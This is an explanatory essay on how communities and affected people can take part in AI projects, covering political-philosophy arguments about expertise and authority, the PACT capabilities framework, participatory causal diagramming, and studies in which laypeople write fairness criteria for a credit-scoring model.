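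An office could save even more by asking a language model to answer as a claimant would. So far this looks like a poor substitute for asking claimants. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes Wang and colleagues' finding that a model told to speak for a group more often gives outsiders' view of the group than the members' own, and makes the members sound too much alike. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the entire demographic identity assigned to a model shifted its answers by less than 2% of the gap between them and real survey results. The answers were least trustworthy for racial groups.

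Better models might correct these errors. *Justice After Identity* (2026) accepts that officials could use simulated people to anticipate objections, but argues that a government cannot meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. This would be true even if the model were always right, because predicting what people would say does not let them say it. An accurate survey can also leave them with no power over the decision.

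### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argues that "I am right about what the law should be" does not imply "I should rule" without a further principle connecting the two. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, where he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which these are.

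Estlund thinks that expertise could justify authority only if all reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, and reasonable people will doubt that any particular group knows best. For example, a welfare claimant may accept that an economist can calculate the cost of wrongful payments, but still doubt that the economist is an expert on how to weigh that cost against the fear a home visit causes.

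Estlund was writing against Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks people who know more should have more say. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" seems a much better reason to be in charge than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test of acceptability came close to assuming the democracy it was supposed to defend.

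Caplan's reply is a problem for anyone who wants claimants to decide. Claimants are a minority, so a majority vote would give the decision to people who misjudge them. The case for letting claimants decide must therefore have another basis, probably that they bear the consequences and can't leave. Someone who dislikes a navigation app can delete it, but an applicant with no other income has to accept whatever system the office uses. Estlund objects to one person forcing another to obey merely because the first knows better, so his objection is stronger against a compulsory screening system than against an optional app.

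Other philosophers reject rule by experts on narrower grounds. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a review of Estlund's work, argues that he has not ruled out every form of rule by the knowledgeable. It adds that the available options may depend on who decides. For instance, claimants who trust an office may tell it details of their lives that they would hide from an algorithm they had no say in. The office could then make better decisions with a less expert process.

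*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority must make up for some weakness in the judgement of the person who obeys, and that obeying must not bring back much the same difficulty. A patient who can't read a scan usually does well to rely on a radiologist. But a claimant who can't assess a welfare formula may be equally unable to tell which of two rival economists to follow.

Suppose an office surveyed claimants perfectly and chose exactly the weights they wanted. The claimants still could not revise those weights after seeing the system work, propose another option or stop the project. The office could also quietly drop the survey if its savings target rose the following year. The argument from authority is that claimants should have the powers they lack here, which better information about their preferences would not give them.

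The argument shows that being right doesn't give researchers the right to decide, but it doesn't show that claimants have that right. Unlike a software company, an elected council has a claim to decide, and the taxpayers who fund the benefits have interests too. Justifying more say for claimants than for other voters requires the further premise that people deserve influence in proportion to how much a decision may affect them. Many people find that premise plausible, but Estlund's question doesn't establish it.

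Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, criticizes governments and companies for taking a technocratic shortcut in how they handle AI. Most people can agree that AI should serve general aims such as security and a fair society, but they disagree about what those aims mean, whom they cover and how many future generations to consider. Policymakers and companies go straight from the general aim to a law or a product, as though experts could settle these questions.

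In Amsterdam, nearly everyone could agree that the city should pay the right people the right amount. The shortcut would be to use that agreement to set a threshold for flagging applications, without asking residents how many needless investigations they would accept.

Coeckelbergh accepts that a diagnostic tool needs advice from doctors and engineers, but he thinks citizens should also take part in decisions about such tools and be able to contest them. He draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which citizens have a duty to help bring about the common good as well as a right to enjoy it.

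Coeckelbergh's complaint fits the view that people create at least part of the common good by working out together what it requires. It fits less well when the dispute is about facts, such as the bias that researchers measured in the American health-care algorithm. It also leaves open who should take the missing step. A parliament or a citizens' assembly could do so, but neither would necessarily include many claimants. A duty to participate would fall hardest on people with little time, which counts against wider participation.

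### What research habits leave out

Even a research team that has permission from everyone concerned and sincerely wants to do good may turn the situation into a problem that its methods can solve, and leave out what made the situation difficult. *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018) proposes four questions to catch this: What is the problem? Who defines it? What is the role of knowledge? What are the important side effects and dynamics, such as feedback loops?

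Her example is "the drug problem". This could mean that people use drugs, that they sell them, that users commit crimes, or that users become homeless or die. For an addict in withdrawal, it could mean that there aren't enough drugs. These definitions lead to very different systems. If the problem is drug crime and the data are past arrests, the software will send police to places where they have already arrested many people. The police then make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction.

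If the problem is that drug users die, researchers might follow the example of a project that Berendt describes. Its analysts showed how often addicts died of overdoses shortly after leaving prison. The project then handed out emergency kits with an antidote and basic instructions, and deaths fell significantly. The analysts used data to find the people at risk and check the result, but the antidote saved the lives. A campaign warning addicts that drugs were dangerous would have told them what they already knew.

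Berendt, a computer scientist, traces the difficulty to the way engineers work. They have to restate a vague complaint as a precise task, a move from one defined state to another. This precision makes their methods powerful, but in restating the complaint they make assumptions that they can't fully formalise, and they tend to forget afterwards that they could have made others. Consulting more people may not help if the engineers then force every answer into the same format. The claimant surveys illustrate this too, since participants could express their views about welfare only by choosing a number on a scale or one of two AI programs.

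To see whether researchers asked such questions in practice, Berendt read 99 contributions to four recent conferences and workshops on AI or data science for good. The vast majority had one social goal and one computational goal, and did not consider other ways to frame the problem. Most took the problem from a partner outside the university, such as a city council or health agency, which usually also supplied the data. Only one contribution described an explicit process in which several stakeholder groups helped formulate the technical problem, and one other mentioned that its partners had followed such a process. Only one considered how the system and its surroundings might change each other over time.

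Berendt calls her study exploratory. More than half of the contributions it covers came from a single United Nations summit, mostly as slides with little detail about methods. Researchers also like to present their work as a smooth path from problem to result, so some may have discussed alternatives but not reported them. Projects for "social good" may legitimately serve one group, such as poultry farmers, while a claim to serve the common good requires a wider view.

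Machine-learning research in general is similarly narrow. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a study by Birhane and colleagues of 100 influential papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that the values in them were overwhelmingly about technical performance.

More recent work on AI agents, systems that plan, coordinate or act over time, seems no more closely tied to particular places or populations. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) examined 112 papers from 2015 to 2026 that proposed or studied such agents for social good. Of these, 82 (73%) named no place, 16 claimed a global or very broad scope, and only 14 named a particular country, city, region or population. Twenty-eight papers (25%) reported any deployment or small test, and only five of these were deployments in the field.

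Some 37% to 40% of papers about health or the environment named a place, however broad, compared with 13% of papers about institutions and social policy. Of the 39 papers on peace, justice and strong institutions, only one named a specific place. A flood model may work in many valleys with the right measurements, but an agent that helps people appeal a benefit decision has to follow a particular country's law.

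Nemkova and colleagues coded only titles and abstracts, so these figures describe how researchers present their work. A paper may discuss a town or a tenants' group at length even if its abstract mentions neither. Two language models coded the papers first, and one of the researchers then coded 50 of them without seeing the models' labels. The team also checked by hand whether each of the 112 papers named a place. Some researchers may not need to name a place yet because they are developing a general method for others to adapt. Naming a place also didn't guarantee contact with the people there. Of the papers that named one, 29% reported a deployment or test, compared with 25% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

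Berendt proposes a remedy borrowed from computer security, where companies invite outsiders to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. In her version, people other than the developers, including representatives of affected groups, would challenge a project's claim to do good. They might ask a welfare office why it had defined the problem as incorrect applications rather than confusing forms. The developers would learn a lot, but they would still decide what to do about it.

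Researchers would also still depend on whoever supplied the data. Berendt suggests that they may avoid exploring definitions of a problem that would contradict a partner they rely on. A team that has spent months negotiating access to a welfare office's records would find it hard to tell the office that it should have fixed its form.

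## How can a community decide what problem to solve?

Benefit claimants have no data agreement to protect, so they can say that the form is the problem. But if they join after a research team has accepted a partner's definition of the problem, they can only comment on a choice someone else has made. To choose the problem itself, a community has to join before the project has an aim. It also needs a way to describe what would make life better and some idea of what is preventing it.

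### Opportunities instead of total welfare

Bondi and colleagues want communities to judge AI projects by capabilities, an idea developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. "Functionings" are the things a person may value doing or being, such as having a job, being in good health or taking part in local politics, and a capability is a real opportunity to achieve one of them. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the one fasting could choose to eat.

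Whether people have such an opportunity depends on their skills and health, the resources they can get, and the society around them. A claimant may have a legal right to benefits but be unable to apply because she reads the language badly, has no internet connection, or works whenever the office is open. The United Nations drew on this approach for its Human Development Index, which moved attention away from judging countries by national income.

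Giving extra weight to the worst-off would largely answer Bondi and colleagues' complaint that judging projects by total welfare favours the majority. But they also reject a looser test, on which a project does good if it leaves people better off on balance, and some of their objections to this test are harder to answer. A project that passes it can still deprive someone of a basic right, such as privacy or free expression. What people want also depends on their circumstances, so they might want other things if their lives were better.

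That last objection is also a problem for anyone who asks communities what they want. A claimant who has spent years waiting on hold may ask only for a shorter queue. Asking what she would like to be able to do may reveal more than asking how satisfied she is, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Predictive policing shows how judging a project by its effect on people's capabilities would work. If software sends more officers to a neighbourhood and robberies fall, residents gain the ability to walk home at night. But residents whom the officers keep stopping can do less than before. Bondi and colleagues want the people who live there to decide whether this trade-off is acceptable, with particular attention to those who already have least. This is less exact than a formula, and Bondi and colleagues admit that capabilities are hard to measure. They don't endorse any one way of measuring them.

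### PACT, from finding partners to judging the result

They built a framework on this idea and named it PACT, for "Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies". It consists of questions for researchers to ask throughout a project. They worded the questions so that nobody can answer with just yes or no, because they feared that researchers would treat a checklist as an easy seal of approval.

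The work begins with finding the people a project would affect, often through charities, community organisations or public agencies. Some members of the team helped run two workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai, where local collaborators brought together health officials, non-profits, companies and researchers. The participants identified needs that AI researchers alone would have missed, though the list of attendees does not mention patients. The partners should then identify the groups the project would affect, try to put at least one member of each on an advisory panel, and add any group they discover later.

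Next the partners agree on terms. Community members receive money or other compensation, and anyone who significantly shapes the design gets credit, for example as a co-author. The partners discuss how long the work will take and what could go wrong. They also settle who may end the project, and PACT gives that power to the community's representatives as well as to the researchers. This goes well beyond ordinary consultation, which only lets people comment. The power is limited, though, because the welfare office could hire someone else if a university team left at claimants' request.

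The partners choose which capabilities to pursue only after this. They ask each group what it wants to be able to do, and give priority to the most vulnerable. They look for "fertile" functionings, which tend to lead to others. Reading, for example, helps a person find work and deal with officials. Where groups want different things, PACT favours discussion over voting. The researchers also compare the community's values with their own. A team that wants to stop poaching, for instance, may find that the community considers hunting elephants acceptable. If talking doesn't resolve such a difference, the team may have to drop the project, and it is better to find this out early.

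Bondi and colleagues say little about how to build a system, except that community members should stay involved and developers should release it in stages. They point to Germany's test routes for self-driving cars, where developers get more freedom as the cars meet set criteria.

At the end, the community judges whether people now have the opportunities they chose, and whether they have lost others. If claimants had asked to be able to apply without help, a chatbot might make that possible. But if the office then closed its telephone line, people who need to talk to a person would be worse off, and no measure of the chatbot's accuracy would show it.

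This process is slow. Bondi and colleagues point out that a conventional experiment can take as little as a week to prepare, while a field deployment may take months or years and earns little extra credit from reviewers. Doctoral students and academics without permanent posts bear most of that burden.

### Whose theory of the good is it?

A community that uses PACT chooses its capabilities, but researchers decided that it should think in terms of capabilities. A religious congregation might say that its good lies in serving God, and a trade union might put solidarity ahead of any member's opportunities. Both could probably restate their views in terms of capabilities, but the views might lose part of their meaning.

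Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily integrity and control over one's environment, and argues that every society should secure them. Sen instead leaves the selection to public discussion in each place. Bondi and colleagues side with Sen. They note that Coeckelbergh, in earlier work on AI in health care, relied on Nussbaum's list and did not ask patients which capabilities they wanted.

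A fixed list of what a good life requires protects people whom their own community overlooks. If the men who dominate a village meeting show no interest in girls' schooling, a researcher with a list can object, while one who has promised to follow the community has weaker grounds to do so. A list also guards against low expectations, because an item stays on it even when people have stopped hoping for it. But outsiders who bring a list to a meeting have decided what a good life is before the people there have spoken.

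PACT gives a community less freedom to choose than Sen's view suggests. Bondi and colleagues imagine a community where most people want a heavily polluting factory but those who live beside the site do not. They say the neighbours' concerns must get due weight, because nobody's capabilities are merely a means to someone else's welfare. They also treat liberty and fair distribution as moral constraints on any project. So the community chooses within limits the researchers have set. A framework without such limits would be hard to defend, since the majority could do as it liked. But a team that uses PACT should explain the limits at the first meeting, when people can still object.

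One way to find out whether capabilities fit is to ask people what they think is good without introducing the theory. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, describes workshops with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton in late 2024. Pairs of local people helped design the workshops and recruited the participants, looking for people AI research usually misses. A third of the participants had experience of poverty and about a quarter had a disability. The researchers asked about a good society in its own right, partly to make it easier for people to reject AI.

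Participants talked about decent housing, enough food, doctors' appointments they could get, clean air and secure incomes. Much of this translates easily into capabilities. But they kept returning to relationships. Someone in Belfast named her grandmother as all the good in the world, and people in Southampton repeatedly mentioned street parties, which nobody can have alone. Capabilities can cover this too, for example as the opportunity to live among people one can rely on, but few participants would have started with the individual's opportunities.

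People in all three places wanted safety, by which they mostly meant steady money, reliable work and neighbours who look out for one another. The police and the army came up only twice. A developer could badly misread the word "safety" by taking it as a request for crime prediction.

After the workshops, the researchers drew up four expectations and developed them with participants. AI should be fair and support people's talents, care for human and community needs, take future generations into account, and be used only where it is necessary and effective. These expectations are too broad to help a community choose a project, and almost any developer could claim to meet them. The complaints about port pollution in Southampton and rents in Brixton are much more useful for choosing one. The sample was not meant to be representative, and many participants already volunteered or campaigned, so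 other residents might have talked less about community.

### Drawing the causes of a problem

A developer may know that residents want secure incomes without knowing what makes their incomes insecure. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposes that residents and developers work this out together by drawing a diagram of the causes.

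Every project rests on a causal theory, a belief about what leads to what. For example, the developers of the American health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs assumed that extra care for high-risk patients would reduce overall spending, and that sicker patients had spent more in the past, regardless of who they were. The second assumption was false for many Black patients because they had less access to care. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) argues that nobody's causal theory can be complete, because each person sees only part of a society and people are bad at tracing feedback loops and long delays in their heads.

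In community-based system dynamics, people who live with a problem meet and describe it by writing down the things that rise and fall and connecting them with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the two things move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. In a lending system, more loan payments raise people's credit scores, so that arrow gets a plus. More defaults lower the scores, so that arrow gets a minus. The group then looks for loops, where a chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

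In an invented example, a welfare office and some claimants both draw what happens when applications contain mistakes.

- **The office's loop:** mistakes → (+) investigations → (−) mistakes
- **The claimants' loop about time:** mistakes → (+) investigations → (−) staff time for helping applicants → (−) mistakes
- **The claimants' loop about fear:** mistakes → (+) investigations → (+) fear of the office → (−) questions from applicants → (−) mistakes

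The office believes that investigations make people more careful. In its loop, more mistakes lead to more investigations, which reduce mistakes. This loop has one minus sign, and an odd number of minus signs makes a loop balancing, meaning that it counteracts change. In the claimants' loops, more investigations leave caseworkers with less time to help and make applicants afraid to ask questions, so people make more mistakes, which lead to more investigations. Each of these loops has two minus signs, and an even number makes a loop reinforcing.

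All three loops could be at work at once, and the drawing doesn't show which is strongest, but the office can use it to decide what to measure. If an investigation takes four hours and helping someone with the form takes one, each extra investigation takes the time of four help sessions. If half of all investigations find a mistake and one help session in four prevents one, an extra investigation finds half a mistake on average, while the four help sessions would have prevented one. Leaving aside any effect on how careful people are, the extra investigation is worthwhile only if fewer than one help session in eight prevents a mistake.

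The drawing can also change what a model has to predict. Under the office's theory, it is useful to predict which submitted applications contain mistakes, so developers would train the model on the results of past investigations. If the claimants are right, it is more useful to predict who will get stuck on the form, so that a caseworker can call them before they submit it. The people at the top of the list would get an offer of help instead of a home visit.

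Requests for help would be a poor label, though developers might choose them because the office already records them. In the loop about fear, frightened applicants don't ask for help, so the model would rate them as needing little, much as the health-care algorithm underrated the needs of patients who had spent little. A better label might be whether an applicant later had to correct an answer. The group might also decide that it needs no model, because a shorter form would weaken all three loops.

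Martin and colleagues recommend next making a stock and flow diagram, which adds quantities to the drawing so that a computer can simulate it. A stock is something that grows or shrinks, such as the number of people with a loan, and flows are the rates at which people join or leave. Modellers draw a cloud wherever they stop keeping track. In the lending example, people who default go into a cloud, so the model leaves out what happens to them afterwards. Their neighbours may know that they borrow from relatives or lose their homes, and could ask the modellers to add an arrow for that.

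Martin and colleagues think the health-care error probably would not have happened if African American community members had taken a fair part in defining the problem. This is plausible but untested. Patients could not have measured the bias, but they could have told the developers that they or their relatives often went without care. Such reports would have been reason enough to doubt cost as a measure of need, though the developers might have ignored them.

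Researchers have used the method on maternal health, food supplies and mental health, but Martin and colleagues do not report a trial on an AI project. Residents' causal theories can be wrong too. A confident facilitator could also steer a group toward a preconceived diagram. This is one reason the method is meant to teach communities to do the modelling themselves.

### Panels on a draft

*Diverse Voices*, a guide from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, describes a cheaper method, in which organisers choose a draft technology policy and work out which groups its authors have probably overlooked. They bring together a panel for each group, made up of "experiential experts" who belong to the group or work closely with it. Panel members discuss the draft and might say what they wish it included, or what mistakes an official could make because of its wording. The organisers pass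 these comments to the authors before the final version reaches policymakers.

The Tech Policy Lab tried this with a white paper on augmented reality, which overlays digital images on what a person sees. It held separate panels for people with disabilities, current and former prisoners, and women. Separate panels make it easier to hear a point that might get lost in a mixed meeting.

The method needs a draft, so somebody has usually chosen the problem already. A panel of claimants who read a plan for a screening algorithm can improve the appeals procedure, but may feel it is too late to ask for a simpler form. An office could avoid this by showing panels a one-page description of the difficulty and several possible responses before it asks for bids. Bondi and colleagues also mention informal sessions that begin with how people work now and what would help them, and leave open whether to use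 technology at all.

### What community organisations wanted and what they got

Researchers rarely meet a community directly and instead work with a charity, an international organisation or a government agency. For *Come to us first* (2024), Lin, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 16 people from such organisations about 14 AI projects, in fields such as farming, public health and refugee aid.

Funders often chose the problem. One organisation offered a technology company several ideas, and the company picked one that was not the organisation's priority. The grant paid for three months of work by students, who produced a model and a publication, but the organisation never used the model. Someone else described building a data platform with everything the funder wanted, and warned that such platforms can fail in the field because nobody else wants them in that form.

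The organisations did a lot of work. One team measured grass at about a thousand points to train a model that estimates grassland quality from satellite data. Staff on a maternal health project had to win people's trust before mothers would give out their phone numbers. An official who saw students report more than 90% accuracy suspected that their model had fitted its training data too closely.

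Many of the people interviewed expected a working tool, but only two of the 14 projects reached deployment. One produced a chatbot that answers farmers' questions, and the other a platform that helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections. The election project used a simple linear regression, a much older and simpler technique than most of what people now call AI. Other interviewees said they had still learned something, or that the publicity helped them raise money. Lin and colleagues interpret these responses as people lowering their goals after a disappointment.

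The organisations wanted researchers to come to them before choosing a topic, share the leadership, and train their staff so that a tool would remain in use after the researchers left. Lin and colleagues report that both deployed projects had all of these features, which is encouraging, but two successes can't prove much. Seven of the 14 projects began with the organisation itself, including both that were deployed. If who started a project made no difference, both successes would still fall among those seven about 23% of the time. Some projects were also unfinished at the time of the interviews.

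The sample probably makes the field look more successful than it is, because Lin and colleagues found the projects through public websites and reports, where successful work is easier to find. They also interviewed staff, not farmers or refugees. An organisation knows its community far better than a visiting computer scientist does, but it has its own interest in winning grants and looking innovative. One person who works with refugees was furious at companies that offer to test their products on refugees. Refugees might well agree, but the researchers did not ask them.

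### Deciding against AI

Even a team with close local ties may not give people a clear chance to refuse. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) describes BizChat, a tool that uses a language model to draft business plans. The team introduced it in 2025 through four workshops at Prototype PGH, a feminist makerspace and small business centre in Pittsburgh where one of the researchers had been a member for years. The team chose business plans because lenders and grant programmes ask for them, and because local business owners at earlier workshops had been too busy for general lessons on AI.

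The tool did what its makers intended. Two owners said that writing a plan used to take them six months and now took an hour or less. One of them, who makes jewellery and clothing, used her plan to get into a large fashion event, after a friend helped with the financial projections. But a business adviser worried that a polished plan could win money for people who lack the skills to run a business. If she is right, lacking a plan was only part of the problem. Users made fewer than one manual edit each on average, and the researchers did not formally evaluate the plans.

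Of the 48 people who used BizChat, 18 refused to let the researchers collect their data. They could still use the whole tool, so they were refusing only the research. Refusing the AI was harder, because Romero Lauro and colleagues advertised help with business plans and played down the technology to avoid scaring off people who felt anxious about AI. The director of another makerspace, who had never opened ChatGPT, objected that this made using AI seem normal without giving people a clear choice. The researchers accept that they may have made informed refusal harder, and recommend telling people from the start that a project involves AI.

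Communities can decide against AI at this stage, but they need to know that somebody is proposing it and to have a funded alternative. A charity offered an AI model or nothing will probably take the model and hope to learn something. The organisations in Lin and colleagues' study often faced this kind of choice because the grants paid for AI. Funders could instead pay for a few months of work on defining the problem, and promise the rest of the money whether or not the solution turns out to be AI.

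A refusal also has to bind someone. Under PACT, the community's representatives can end their partnership with the researchers, and a charity can decline a company's offer. Claimants have no such power over a welfare office. In Amsterdam, a council representing benefit recipients asked for the project to stop, but the decision remained with the city. For the council's refusal to count, the city would have had to agree in advance to respect it, or at least to explain publicly why it was going ahead.

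A community's decision to reject AI can also harm some of its members. Two of the Belfast participants, who campaign for neurodivergent people, had found that AI put them on a more equal footing with others, and thought it could help other people in the same way. If their neighbours had voted to keep it out of local services, the two would have lost something they valued.

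## How can people state what fairness they expect of a system?

People who accept a system, or who can't refuse it, may still want to set conditions on how it treats them. One loan applicant might tell a bank that part-time work shouldn't count against her, and another that women should have the same chance of getting a loan as men. Before the bank can check its model against these fairness expectations, someone has to turn them into fairness criteria, each with a quantity to measure and a limit on it.

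Researchers have tried three ways of learning what fairness people expect of a system. They show people decisions and infer an idea of fairness from their reactions, explain the experts' metrics and let people choose among them, or help people write their own criteria.

### Judging decisions

People can say whether a decision looks fair without using mathematics, but researchers can't easily tell what their reasons are. For example, a participant who objects when a bank denies a loan to a part-time nurse may think that the nurse would have repaid it, that part-time work is irrelevant, or that banks are too hard on women. Each reason would require a different change to the model.

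Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to use people's answers to a series of questions to infer why they judge one algorithm more discriminatory than another. They paid 100 online workers to judge predictions of crime and another 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer. Each question showed ten invented people of different races and genders, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm discriminated more.

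The researchers compared each participant's answers with four metrics, which were demographic parity and three others based on the algorithms' errors. They started by giving each metric a 25% probability of best describing the participant. If the first answer was twice as likely under demographic parity as under each of the others, the probability of demographic parity rose to 40%. The researchers chose each question based on earlier answers, so they needed about 20 questions per person instead of the 600 or more that random selection would have required.

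Demographic parity clearly matched the judgments of 80 of the 100 people who assessed crime predictions and 73 of those who assessed cancer predictions. This surprised Srivastava and colleagues, who had expected people to care more about errors. One typical participant complained that an algorithm "expected only black females" to reoffend, without mentioning who actually did. The display may have encouraged this, since counting the flagged people in each group is much easier than working out an error rate. When the researchers did the calculations for two groups of 20 participants, demographic parity still matched 17 people for crime, but only nine for cancer.

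The method could only find ideas already on the researchers' list. Someone who thought courts shouldn't use such predictions at all still had to pick an algorithm. Srivastava and colleagues also point out that participants had no personal stake in the result. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects to this kind of research because it assumes that people are good judges of what is fair. This assumption is a serious problem if a bank treats the most popular metric as the correct one, but less so if the bank only wants to know what applicants expect.

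Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) asked people about individual cases in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-abuse hotline see a risk score before they decide whether to investigate. The researchers interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. They recruited the parents through social media and parent groups, so the parents had not necessarily had contact with the hotline.

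Participants compared 14 pairs of cases and said whether the algorithm should treat both alike or give one priority. They all agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people put the younger child first and five treated the children equally. Some participants made up a story to fill the gaps in a file, so their answers may have depended on details that no model would have.

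### Choosing among experts' metrics

Cheng and colleagues also asked the same 12 people about three general rules, applied to five characteristics such as the family's race and the child's age. They supported equalised odds (equal error rates across groups) in 67% of answers, equal rates of high-risk predictions in 43%, and leaving the characteristic out of the model in 42%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because people understood the questions differently. One parent said no to equal rates of high-risk predictions, but only meant that an algorithm could be fair without them. Others said no because they disliked forcing the numbers to match, and might have been happy with numbers that matched without being forced.

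The choice of metrics also limits what people can ask for. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a tool for setting school start times in Boston, which was meant to cut bus costs and improve racial equity but didn't win enough support for the city to adopt it. The designers had overlooked families with children at several schools, and poorer parents in particular often couldn't change their working hours. A parent who had to choose between demographic parity and equalised odds couldn't have raised either problem.

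Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, offered a wider choice. They analysed the answers of 26 people without AI expertise, who each spent nearly two hours examining a model that rated loan applicants as having good or bad credit. Participants selected which applicant features they thought mattered for fairness. For each feature, they chose one of eight metrics or described their own, then set a limit on how much unfairness they would accept.

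People made 128 pairings of a feature with a metric. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times. It requires that a person's rating stay the same if one feature, such as age, changes and nothing else does. People described their own metric 28 times, mostly by combining existing ones, and never chose demographic parity.

By contrast, 80% of participants in Srivastava and colleagues' study of crime predictions gave answers that matched demographic parity. The topics and the people were different, but the way participants were asked probably mattered too. Most of the earlier participants never saw a metric, while the later ones read about the strengths and weaknesses of each. A developer who has used only one method should therefore be careful about saying which metric the public considers fair.

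Participants set stricter limits than developers, who often accept a deviation of about 10%. On average, participants accepted 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and only 3.2% for equalised odds between foreign workers and others. But Luo and colleagues didn't ask participants what they would give up to meet these limits, such as some of the model's accuracy, and it is easy to demand near-perfect fairness without considering such trade-offs.

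The researchers recruited 30 people but left four out of the main analysis. These four wanted the model to use the right facts to judge whether someone could afford a loan, and were less concerned with how the ratings differed between groups. Leaving them out made sense in a study of outcomes, but a bank that offered its customers only outcome metrics would never hear this view. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), an earlier study by the same team, 18 people chose metrics individually and then negotiated over them.

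### Writing one's own criteria

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training turned their ideas of fairness into tests, starting from their own words. Each took about 95 minutes. They worked with a model trained on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, including savings, job, age and whether the applicant had a registered telephone. The model's ratings were right 76% of the time.

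The researchers explained the features and the model, then asked what fairness meant to each participant. They introduced eight existing metrics only after that, as examples of how to measure an idea. Participants then built criteria in a prototype program, where they could choose features, define groups and set conditions. If the program couldn't express an idea, they described or sketched it and a researcher wrote the code on the spot. At the end, participants saw how the model did on their criteria.

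Most participants thought about biases that other people might face, but five drew on their own lives. One blamed a past rejection on being an immigrant. Participants also set their own boundaries between groups. One wanted to protect applicants under 25 and over 65, whereas researchers who use this dataset usually protect only the young.

Together the participants wrote 47 criteria, between one and five each.

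| Type of criterion | Criteria | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One existing metric | 15 | 8 | Unskilled workers with good credit are as likely to get a good rating as others with good credit |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 | Changing an applicant's gender doesn't change the rating, and women and men get good ratings at the same rate |
| New outcome measure | 6 | 5 | The model wrongly rates few people with good credit as bad |
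| Rule about the procedure | 18 | 12 | The model doesn't use gender, foreign-worker status or telephone |

Of the 15 criteria that used one existing metric, only two concerned a legally protected feature, age in one and gender in the other. The rest covered unprotected features such as a person's job. Participants did care about gender, though, since it also came up in combined criteria and in rules about the procedure.

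Three of the new outcome measures limited the share of people with good credit whom the model wrongly rated as having bad credit, without comparing groups. The usual group metrics set no such limit.

Procedural fairness concerns how a system reaches its decisions rather than who gets what. Of the 18 procedural criteria participants wrote, ten banned certain features from the model and eight set rules for how much a feature could count. Two-thirds of the participants wrote at least one such criterion when given the chance, so offering people only outcome metrics to choose from probably misses a common concern. One participant ranked a procedural criterion above accuracy because the "correct" ratings in the data might reflect the prejudices of bank staff.

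This is good evidence that people without training can write precise criteria if they have help, but much weaker evidence of which criteria the public would write. Luo and colleagues recruited participants through public notices and a university's social media, and 11 of the 18 had a master's degree. The dataset dates from 1994 and gives loan amounts in Deutschmarks. Half of the 47 criteria used existing metrics, alone or in combination, and the researchers had explained those metrics just before participants began writing.

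### From plain words to a formula

The example about unskilled workers came from a 46-year-old IT manager. In the program she selected job as the feature, unskilled workers as the group to protect, and equal opportunity as the metric. This gave the following criterion:

P(rated good | good credit, unskilled) = P(rated good | good credit, any other job)

P stands for probability, and the words after the bar define which people to count. Suppose 41 of 50 unskilled workers with good credit get a good rating, as do 450 of 500 other people with good credit. The rates are 82% and 90%, so the model passes if she accepts a gap of ten percentage points but fails if she accepts only five.

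Most participants set limits of 20% or less, and in a small group a few people's ratings can determine whether the model passes. Luo and colleagues set aside 200 applicants for testing. If 25 of them were unskilled workers with good credit, changing one person's rating would move the group's rate by four percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that audits with fixed limits often report violations in small groups that are only noise, and proposes statistical tests that account for group size. Luo and colleagues' program generated artificial applicants for missing groups, which let participants see a result, but one based partly on people who didn't exist.

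A 19-year-old man had a procedural idea of fairness. He thought that credit history and savings should affect the rating and that credit history should matter most. Gender and age could stay in the data but shouldn't make any difference. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, ω, and adds up the results, so his view became a set of rules about weights:

- ω(credit history) ≠ 0
- ω(savings) ≠ 0
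- ω(gender) = 0
- ω(age) = 0
- ω(credit history) > ω(every other feature)

His formula requires the model to follow all five rules, but the program scored procedural criteria by the percentage of rules that the model followed. A model that used gender but obeyed the other four rules would score 80%, and would pass if he had set a limit above 20%. The last rule, that credit history should matter most, is also less clear than it looks, because a weight depends on the units. Measuring age in months instead of years makes its weight 12 times smaller without changing anyone's rating, and he surely didn't mean for the choice of units to affect whether credit history matters most.

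Translation can also introduce mistakes. Another participant wanted foreign workers with bad credit and short loans to have the same chance of a good rating as other workers in that position. Luo and colleagues describe short loans as those of up to one year, but their formula covers loans of up to 24 months. This may be a slip in the write-up, but only the formula would cover someone with an 18-month loan.

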